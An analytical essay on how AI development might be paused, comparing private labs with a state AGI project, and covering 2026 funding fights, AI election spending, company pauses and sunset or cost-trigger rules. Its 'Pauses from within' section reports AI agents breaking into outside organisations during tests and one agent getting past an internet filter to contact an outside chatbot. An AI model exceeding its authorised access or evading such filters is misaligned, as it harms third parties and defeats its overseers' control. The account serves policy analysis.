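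Genesis's leaders are openly building a constituency for the programme. There is nothing sinister in this, because any official who believed in a ten-year programme would want lasting support for it, and Congress is entitled to see what it is paying for. Backing in law would help the programme last, since David Lewis found that agencies created by law were less likely to end than those created by executive action. Genesis is a programme, not an agency, but a later president could revoke Trump's order alone, whereas repealing a law would require Congress.

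So far Congress has been less generous than Gil hoped. The administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee Genesis, and appropriators in both chambers refused. Their refusal may have had little to do with AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) explains that the money was to come from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law. The administration wanted to take another $3.5 billion from the same law for power stations, and the House Appropriations Committee left out both transfers. The committee still claimed in its summary that the bill furthered the Genesis order.

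Chuck Fleischmann, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee responsible, had a local interest in the request, because his Tennessee district includes Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which leads one of the 12 larger projects. The full committee still approved the bill without the new office's money, by 34 votes to 25 (Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Pass Energy And Water Bill With Less NNSA Funds*). Older research programmes did better. The administration wanted to cut the department's biological and environmental research from $854 million to $396 million, but the committee recommended $800 million. This is consistent with established constituencies having more influence than new ones, although the committee may simply have thought the research was good.

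The Senate committee's draft, released in November, recommended up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three offices. That is well under half of what the administration wanted for the new office alone, but still a large sum for a programme barely a year old. Fleischmann told a conference in October that he expected the energy and water bill to pass before 11 December, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*.

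As of 3 December 2026 Congress had not settled the matter. None of the 12 annual spending bills had become law by 30 November. The House had passed three and the Senate none (IBTimes UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*). A temporary law was funding the department and its laboratories at 2026 levels until 11 December. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said another such law appeared inevitable. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, expected the next one to last into February or March (Trapnell (2026), *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

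A temporary law of this kind keeps existing programmes going without a separate vote on each, so it helps the Genesis work already under way and holds back the new office. Congress can make exceptions, and the White House has asked for several, including $5 billion for Golden Dome. When Congress cannot agree on a budget, a programme's opponents lose an annual chance to stop it, even if it has no defenders.

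Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). The studies of terminations give mixed evidence on whether this puts Genesis at risk, since programmes ended more often after a shift in Congress but agencies were safer under divided government. Genesis has some support from both parties, and most of its second-phase money has gone to institutions in states that usually elect Democrats, so the new majority has little obvious reason to single it out.

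### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The private companies can already spend money on elections, which Gil's department cannot do. In 2026, two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not give the money to candidates. NDTV Profit describes the networks' spending and results, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes their aims and donors.

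| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state AI laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Prominent backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; Anthropic, which gave to a related non-profit |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own figures |
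| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

These totals are uncertain. Tech Influence Watch, an independent tracker, counted only $79 million from AI super PACs. Its count covered House and Senate races, whereas Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the non-profit from using its gift on elections. This partly separates the company from the campaigns, although the gift can still pay for other advocacy.

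Leading the Future backed 41 winners, but this record is less impressive than it looks because the group spent much of its money in safe seats. Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending by late October had gone to contested general elections. Donating to a candidate who would have won anyway may gain the donor goodwill, but it does not change who sits in Congress.

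They had fought hardest over a New York primary in June. Alex Bores, who helped to write the state's AI safety law, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in the House. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, and he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not replace Bores with an opponent of regulation. But it may have punished him for helping to write the law, which could deter other state legislators.

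Candidates backed by Leading the Future did not always agree with its funders. Byron Donalds, a Republican it backed in Florida, endorsed state AI rules that the funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's biggest beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. In South Carolina, a super PAC linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Public First helped to elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had written two of the broadest state AI laws.

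The industry may not need to win many elections, though. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the vote that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. President Trump could also veto it. But the 60-vote requirement also protects the state laws that the group dislikes, because Congress would normally need 60 senators to override them. As long as neither side has 60 votes, companies can expect weak federal rules alongside whatever laws the states pass. State capitals are therefore an important target for their lobbyists, and a company with users in every state cannot easily avoid a strict law in California or New York.

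Public opinion was also moving against them. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The Democrats' victory is only weak evidence of opposition to AI, since voters were also thinking about an unpopular war and much else. But campaign money works best on subjects that voters ignore, as most of them ignored the B-1, and by November 2026 voters were paying attention to AI.

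The companies disagree much more about rules than about whether to build. NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI. The companies resemble the contractors that competed for the stealth bomber, all of which wanted Congress to buy one. But a bomber company had nothing to gain from a stricter Pentagon, whereas Anthropic has paid for a campaign for rules that would limit its own products. Anthropic might benefit if the rules burdened its rivals more, but it may also believe what it says about the risks.

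### Data centres and their neighbours

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The 2026 total is more than ten times what the federal government spent on the whole F-22 programme before it stopped buying the fighter. Much of the money pays for data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. A long pause would threaten the orders of chip makers, electricity companies and construction firms, as well as the money that lenders and shareholders put into the building.

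*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa was elected governor of Texas and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after both had appealed to voters' unease about data centres. The article describes the two states as centrepieces of the construction boom, so judging by earlier weapons programmes, one would expect them to want to keep their data centres. On the same day, by Stan's count, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions.

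The likely explanation is that a data centre employs many builders for a year or two and then usually needs only a small permanent staff, whereas an aircraft plant can support a town for decades. The neighbours are left with the building, and may also face noise and higher electricity prices. As with the Army's Sentinel missile sites, these burdens fall on people who live close together and know about them in advance. The construction unions and the landowners who sell the sites have an interest in the boom, but a worker who has finished one data centre needs another to build, and it may be in another state.

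A town that rejects a data centre hasn't voted to restrain AI, since the company may build in the next county and many of the voters who said no probably use its products. But local opposition to Sentinel grew into a national argument about missile defence, and the exit poll suggests that the same may have happened with AI. If so, local opponents could become allies of people who want limits on AI for other reasons.

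### Pauses from within

The strongest restraint of 2026 came from the companies themselves. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest such training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

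OpenAI's second pause was wider. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as a web browser. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) gives this sequence, but the Associated Press linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards.

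At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic's pause followed break-ins by its own models. On 30 July the company disclosed that they had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said it had halted outside tests of hacking skills and paused some riskier forms of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

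These decisions show that a company with billions at stake can stop some of its work quickly, without a vote in Congress or an order from a regulator. However, most of them came after the companies had lost control of their own systems and other organisations had suffered for it, when carrying on would have invited lawsuits and official investigations. A company in that position would often stop out of self-interest. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a planned product over what its own tests had found, before any customer had used it. But that delayed only one model, and neither company offered to stop developing more capable AI.

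Employees have sometimes pressed for restraint against their employers' apparent interests. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million earlier in the year and planned to give the same again, but he withdrew after the Bores race because so many OpenAI staff objected. Workers in the industry also wrote a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Many AI researchers joined these companies because they worried about the technology, whereas Lockheed's workers had no comparable reason to want fewer F-22s. AI researchers can also usually find another job and are hard to replace, so executives have to listen to them. But they are part of the constituency too, since many own shares whose value depends on the next model.

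Anthropic had loosened its most important promise months before any of this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will develop and release more powerful models, used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the change also makes the promise weakest when the race is closest, which is when a pause is likely to harm the company most.

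On 12 September Amodei tried to deal with this problem in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the outside evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Altman said he agreed and that OpenAI would match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had just delayed a model over safety and security, implied three days later that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

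## Would a state AGI project be harder to stop than private companies?

An AI company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a rival. A single government project would have no rivals at home, so a president could in principle stop the country's work on AGI with one order. But the project would have its own agency, a military purpose and secrecy, all of which have helped weapons programmes survive.

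### From a Manhattan Project to a task force

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued for a government project that June. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, to give whoever had it military dominance over everyone else. He wanted the United States to develop it first and hoped that the country's constitutional checks would prevent abuse of that power.

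Congress has not set up a state AGI project. In September 2026 President Trump said he would create an AI force modelled on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The Space Force is a branch of the armed forces with its own budget and thousands of staff. On 4 October Trump instead announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. It will not work as a research laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* points out.

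The name is also misleading about the technology. On 29 September Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the order kept the existing legal definition of AI, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. The task force therefore deals with AI in general, and nobody has told it to build the kind of system Aschenbrenner had in mind.

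Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. He works with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, Curi (2026) wrote that the Force would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

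The Force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It told AI companies to report incidents and began a 120-day review of the technology's risks and opportunities (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so its report is due in February 2027.

On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments are the task force's most concrete results so far, but the deadlines are voluntary.

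### For and against a single project

Someone who wanted to keep the option of stopping might well prefer a government project. A president could command it, Congress could refuse to fund it, and stopping it would ruin no shareholders. A foreign government that wanted limits would have to deal with only one organisation.

The project would also end the race among domestic companies, though perhaps not completely, because rival teams inside it could still compete. State missile programmes have had similar rivalries. In 1957 the American Army and Air Force promoted rival missile defences, and in 1969 the Soviet Union could not choose between two missile designers and built both missiles.

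A state project might, on the other hand, be harder to stop than private companies. If the government set it up to protect the country from China, anyone who wanted to stop it would have to explain why the danger had passed or why the project made it worse. Secrecy would deprive critics of evidence. A permanent agency would outlast the president who created it, and people in the districts that housed its sites would want to keep them.

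The government would also promote the technology while deciding whether it was safe. The Atomic Energy Commission had both jobs for civilian nuclear power, and Congress gave them to separate agencies when it abolished the commission in 1975. AI policy already has a milder form of this conflict. Under its charter, the Super Intelligence Force is to plan for AI-enabled threats "while preventing overregulation", according to Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'*.

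On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will organise prosecutions involving AI and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Three days later PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to one of its offices. This arrangement might only improve coordination, but if the government owned the most advanced AI system, these officials would be judging their own president's project.

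### Would the government use its lead to pause?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Hadshar and Davidson, compares one Western project with several. They say firmly that nobody should be confident centralisation would be good. They tentatively guess that it would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate too much power.

Hadshar and Davidson argue that the United States might move further ahead of China if it pooled all its AI chips. A country with a long lead can stop for a while without being overtaken, so faster progress now could allow a longer pause later, around the point where AI becomes smarter than people. They think a pause at that point would be especially valuable for safety work.

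They give several reasons why this might not work. China might pool its own chips in response, try harder to steal the American models, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. A single project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. Even if the lead grew, the government might find it politically harder to use that lead for a pause, having justified the project by the need to beat China.

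Both sides of this argument have some historical support. Eisenhower suspended nuclear tests in 1958 after his science advisers concluded that a halt would keep the United States ahead. But the United States kept making nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had them. In 1946 it did offer to put atomic energy under international control, on terms that the Soviet Union rejected.

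The original Manhattan Project is closer to what Hadshar and Davidson fear. Its scientists had worked largely out of fear of a German bomb, but nearly all carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue, so the project's momentum was not the only reason the work continued.

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is the best counter-example to the claim that state programmes block restraint, because he gave up a supposed deterrent without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. However, his advisers thought the weapons had little military value. Few officials would think that about AGI, unless they came to believe that nobody could control it.

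Private development has this problem too. Clayton said in October that "the risk of not being first is high," and the companies he wanted to be first were private. A state project would probably make that argument harder to abandon, because officials would have staked their careers on it.

Hadshar and Davidson also list the ways they could be wrong, which together can make a good case for centralisation. Perhaps only one heavily guarded project could keep its models from thieves. Governments may never manage to regulate a race among companies, and China may lack the chips to respond to an American project. If AI is likely enough to escape human control, preventing that could matter more than avoiding concentrated power. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10 per cent, so someone who thinks it is 50 per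 cent could accept much of their analysis and still want a single project.

The events of 2026 strengthen part of this defence. Several companies lost control of AI agents, and Congress did not pass binding rules for them, so regulating several projects looks harder than Hadshar and Davidson suggested in 2024. But they think the success of either approach depends heavily on the same government, so if it can't regulate six companies, it may not run one project well.

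The power a state AGI project might hold could also make it harder to stop. The weapons laboratories could lobby presidents but not defy them. If an AGI project had sole control of the country's most capable AI, its leaders might be able to ignore an order or help a president ignore Congress. No past weapons programme offers a close parallel, so this argument rests on reasoning alone.

Hadshar and Davidson think that how well either arrangement is done matters more than the number of projects. They suggest, for example, a central project that only trains and tests the basic models, then shares them with companies that adapt and sell them. This would spread power, but it would also create many companies that sell products built on the project's models and so have strong reason to oppose halting the next model.

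### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but they argue that this advantage makes a race far too dangerous to enter. A rival that believed it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project's data centres. A system able to defeat every army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, whoever ran the system could dominate their own country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race could also help turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war.

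Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, a situation in which each side would prefer to hold back as long as it believes the other will too. They illustrate it with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has these last two figures the other way round, but then holding back would always pay and there would be no dilemma.)

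Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. On these numbers a state should hold back even if it thinks the other side will probably cheat, which is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections need not be perfect.

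The result depends heavily on what a state expects to gain by racing alone. If that gain is worth 9 instead of 2, a state should hold back only when it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. If it is worth more than 10, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about the size of this gain. He thinks an American victory would protect democracy, while they think it could destroy democracy.

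They treat each state as a single rational actor, the first of the three models that Allison compared in 1968. In practice a president would have to ask someone how dangerous the project was, and the decision to proceed could depend on the answer. In another of their examples, Washington goes ahead because it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not.

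The project's own scientists would be best placed to estimate the first figure, and intelligence agencies would supply the second. A small change in either could reverse the decision. In 1957 Livermore's physicists gave Eisenhower a far too optimistic forecast about clean bombs, and in 1978 the laboratory directors gave Carter a pessimistic one about what would happen without nuclear tests. They may have been sincere both times. An AGI project's scientists could similarly influence the choice between racing and restraint through their estimates, without lobbying Congress.

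Katzke and Futerman are more convincing about what states should want than about what they will do. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Neither argument depends on governments being altruistic, but both depend on leaders recognising the danger in time, and a project set up to win the race would give leaders reasons not to recognise it.

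### Five points of comparison

A president who had already decided to stop AGI development could probably stop a state project more easily than private companies, but anyone else would probably find it harder to get the president to make that decision. The table assumes the project has replaced the companies' work on AGI. If the companies carried on, most of the work would continue after the project ended.

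| | Single state project | Private companies | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a stop? | The president, or either chamber of Congress by refusing money | Each company for itself; Congress for all of them, by passing a law | Mostly history |
| Who loses by it? | Agency staff, contractors and host districts | Shareholders, lenders, employees, suppliers and customers | History for the state; mostly reasoning for companies |
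| Who knows enough to call for it? | Insiders and a few officials with clearance | Employees, outside testers, customers and rival companies | History, including the incidents of 2026 |
| Can rival countries verify it? | They can see large sites but not what happens inside | The same, with more sites and many commercial uses to rule out | Some history; mostly reasoning |
| How easily is it reversed? | Easily, unless the government disperses the staff and computers | Easily, unless a law forbids it | History for the state; mostly reasoning for companies |

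The clearest reason a state project would be easier to stop is that Congress would have to keep paying for it. The House ended the Superconducting Super Collider by refusing to fund it, although the president and the Senate wanted to continue. To stop private companies, Congress would have to pass a new law, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. A president might try emergency powers, but the companies could challenge their use in court. A company can pause its own work within days, as OpenAI did, but it can't make its competitors follow.

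Congress has less control over a secret project. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion during the war, and only a handful of legislators knew what it was for. But secrecy can also hurt a project by keeping its staff from seeking public support, as it did at Fort Detrick.

Fewer people would probably lose money if a state project ended than if private AI were halted for a long time, which would also hurt pension funds and businesses that rely on AI products. If the project's sites were mostly data centres, they might create weaker local interests than bomber factories did. But before a state project could replace the companies' AGI work, the government would have to close that work or take it over, and the companies' shareholders would fight this as hard as any later ban.

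The greatest disadvantage of a state project is that fewer people outside it would know enough to object. The University of California committee that examined the warhead designers in 1987 relied heavily on the designers' own briefings, and the Soviet authorities falsely blamed bad meat for the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk. OpenAI and Anthropic also have reasons to hide accidents, but both published accounts after their AI agents broke into other organisations in 2026. A state project could classify a similar accident. Forethought also argues that a country with only one project has fewer outside experts who could spot wrongdoing and would have a reason to expose it.

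Verification might be easier for a state project than people expect. Katzke and Futerman draw on research which found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a military technology from its civilian version and the technology isn't used throughout the economy. Inspectors can then check for violations without learning too many other secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would meet both conditions until somebody built it, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see.

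That argument applies better to a government project on its own sites than to the companies, which use similar buildings to train their best models and to serve ordinary customers. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers could train models across many sites or with far fewer chips. Soviet history is only partly encouraging, because satellites exposed the Krasnoyarsk radar but Biopreparat hid its weapons work behind vaccine production for years. Satellites could spot an AI data centre as easily as the radar, but its operators might still disguise what it is used for, as Biopreparat did.

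Neither state nor private control would make a halt last. The American nuclear laboratories kept their weapon designers after the country stopped testing in 1992, so a president can still ask for tests. An AI project might restart even faster, since its staff could save the partly trained model and resume training when ordered. OpenAI resumed its largest training run in August 2026, soon after pausing it. A government could at least dismantle its own computers without buying out shareholders, but it would do so only if it wanted the halt to be hard to reverse.

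### When companies become contractors

The government is more likely to hire the companies than to replace them, because the companies already have the researchers, chips and data centres. Hadshar and Davidson mention defence contracting and public-private partnerships as ways for the government to be heavily involved without there being only one project. The Genesis Mission already relies on computing time from companies.

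The Trump administration moved further in this direction on 5 June 2026, when the president signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the memorandum calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and better protection of their models and data centres against foreign adversaries. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that the memorandum also provides for a classified annex and aims to prevent suppliers from cutting off the military's AI.

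That last aim is reasonable for an army that might lose access to its software during a war, but it could also make restraint harder. If a company withdrew a model because of a dangerous fault, the armed forces would lose it too. Officials might therefore press the company to keep the model running, even if its own engineers wanted to stop.

This mixed arrangement could combine the two constituencies. An agency would defend its mission and contractors would defend their orders, while shareholders, suppliers and districts with data centres would want growth for their usual reasons. The government would also depend on the companies for information about what their models could do. Companies can use campaign money and lobbyists in ways that an agency cannot, and the agency can justify their commercial interests on national security grounds. Weapons programmes have worked like this for decades,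 which is good historical evidence that such an alliance would form, but its strength in AI has to be inferred.

The alliance might be weaker for AI, because the companies don't need the government's money as badly as Rockwell needed the B-1, and many of their employees worry about the technology. But an AI company would have more to lose than Bell Laboratories did by being frank with the government, in its case by saying that the next model was too dangerous to build. Bell could be frank about Safeguard because its telephone business did not depend on missile defence, whereas an AI company may sell much the same model to the Pentagon and to the public.

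The companies' independence also makes it harder for the government to stop the work by cancelling a contract. Boeing would not risk its own money to build the supersonic transport, so the project ended when Congress stopped paying. In 2026, AI companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars of their own and their investors' money. If Congress cancelled their AGI contracts, they could keep the computers and researchers and continue the work for other customers.

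## Rules that could keep a national AI programme cancellable

Congress could write rules for ending a national AI programme into the law that creates it, before the programme has contractors and host districts to defend it. American legislatures have tried such rules on licensing boards, spying powers, missiles and military bases. Most ended fewer programmes than their supporters had hoped, though one closed hundreds of bases.

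### Expiry dates

A sunset is a date on which a programme's legal authority or funding ends unless the legislature renews it. The US Constitution sets one for army funding, which Congress may not provide for more than two years at a time. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) recounts Alexander Hamilton's argument that this limit would make legislators vote openly on whether to keep an army and give the opposition regular chances to warn the public. Congress still pays for an army, so a sunset does not end something that most legislators want.

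Colorado passed the first modern state sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Typically, auditors or legislative staff review an agency, which then closes unless the legislature votes to keep it. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, counted 505 reviews in 11 states between 2005 and 2014, of which 104, or 21 per cent, ended in elimination. Ohio accounted for 79 of the 104 because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. In the other ten states, 11 per cent of reviews ended in elimination.

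Earlier results were similar. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* (McNeely, 1994) reported that about 13 per cent of the agencies that states reviewed between 1976 and 1989 closed, and that most of those closed were minor. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi guessed that states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would have repealed anyway. These figures probably overstate what a sunset would do to a large technology programme, because a weapons laboratory has far more defenders than a board that licenses a small trade.

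The Center for Effective Government found that 16 of the 32 states that had tried sunset reviews had dropped them. South Carolina did so in 1998 because the reviews cost far more than they brought in. Texas did better, saving an estimated $27 for every dollar it spent on reviews. But a comparison across all the states found no clear difference in spending between those with sunset laws and those without.

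A recent study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt links sunset laws to a 27 per cent rise in a state's output per person within ten years. So large an effect is hard to believe, since the laws mostly closed minor boards, and the estimate shrank when the researchers left out states that lacked a good match. Quandt's summary, the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, also suggests, more plausibly, that agencies learned to survive reviews and that sunsets helped only where legislators might really let something expire.

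Congress has set expiry dates on surveillance powers, which have much stronger defenders than licensing boards do. Parts of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress extended them for three months and then renewed most of them. In June 2026, however, it let Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lapse. The section lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. President Trump wanted to keep it, but seven Republican senators joined Democrats in blocking a renewal (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The House then failed to pass a short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026).

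The spying continued after the lapse because existing court orders allow it until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Senator Mark Warner, who supports the power, said the only way to renew it that year was to attach it to a larger bill. Civil liberties groups wanted it kept out of the annual defence bill, where members could not reject it without rejecting the whole bill (Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*).

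Sunset clauses can also end restraint. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban expire. A law for an AI programme should therefore set an expiry date for the authority to build AI and make the safety rules permanent.

### When a sunset changes the outcome

Blocking a bill is usually easier than passing one, so the result can depend on which side needs a new law. In a simple example, a Senate of 100 members needs 60 votes to pass any bill, and the House and the president accept whatever it passes. Every senator either supports or opposes an AI programme.

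| Senators who support the programme | Permanent programme: opponents need 60 votes to repeal it | Programme with a sunset: supporters need 60 votes to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 vote for repeal, so it ends | 30 vote for renewal, so it ends |
| 45 | 55 vote for repeal, so it continues | 45 vote for renewal, so it ends |
| 65 | 35 vote for repeal, so it continues | 65 vote for renewal, so it continues |

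In this invented example, the sunset changes the outcome whenever the programme has between 41 and 59 supporters, because they can block a repeal but cannot pass a renewal. With 60 votes, supporters can do both, and the sunset only forces another debate.

The sunset matters more if the president would veto a repeal. Opponents would need 67 Senate votes to override the veto, so 34 senators could save a permanent programme, but they could not renew an expiring one. Elbridge Gerry made much the same argument in the First Congress, warning that without an expiry date a president or a single chamber could block repeal of a tax law.

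The sunset matters less if supporters can attach the renewal to a bill that Congress feels it has to pass. Suppose the 45 supporters add the renewal to the defence bill, and 20 of the 55 opponents would rather accept it than delay the bill. The renewal then gets 65 votes, although a majority of senators oppose it.

An expiry date in law also adds less if the programme already needs new money every year, as the Superconducting Super Collider did. Congress often keeps funding programmes after their legal authority has expired, so the law would also have to forbid spending after that date.

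### Cost triggers and the Sentinel missile

A termination trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that stops a programme unless someone formally justifies continuing it. The Pentagon has had one since the 1980s under the Nunn-McCurdy Act (Congressional Research Service, *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*). It applies when a weapon's cost per unit has risen at least 25 per cent above the current estimate or 50 per cent above the original one, known as a "critical" breach. For smaller overruns, the Pentagon only has to report to Congress.

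Since 2009 the law has required the Secretary of Defense to end a programme in critical breach unless he certifies four things:

- The programme is essential to national security.
- The new cost estimate is reasonable.
- The programme matters more than the others that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its managers can control further costs.

There were 24 critical Nunn-McCurdy breaches from 2007 to 2015. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, by the watchdog group POGO, counts only four programmes that ended through the law, about one for every six critical breaches. An earlier GAO audit found 74 significant or critical breaches in 47 programmes since 1997. Serbu reported that the auditors could identify only one cancellation caused by repeated breaches, that of the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter.

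These counts may understate the law's effect, because the Pentagon also cancelled some expensive programmes on its own, and managers may have controlled costs to avoid a breach. Breaches fell from about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). Tighter budgets and fewer new programmes could also explain the fall.

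The law has several weaknesses that would matter for AI. The official who certifies a weapon runs the department that wants it. Certification can come as late as 255 days after a manager first suspects a critical breach. Senator John Tower complained in 1981 that such reports were like "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". The law exempts the most sensitive classified programmes.

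The law can also trigger false alarms. When the Air Force halved its order for one small bomb, the price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. But the fixed development costs were spread over fewer bombs, so the official unit cost rose 17 per cent, which counted as a breach.

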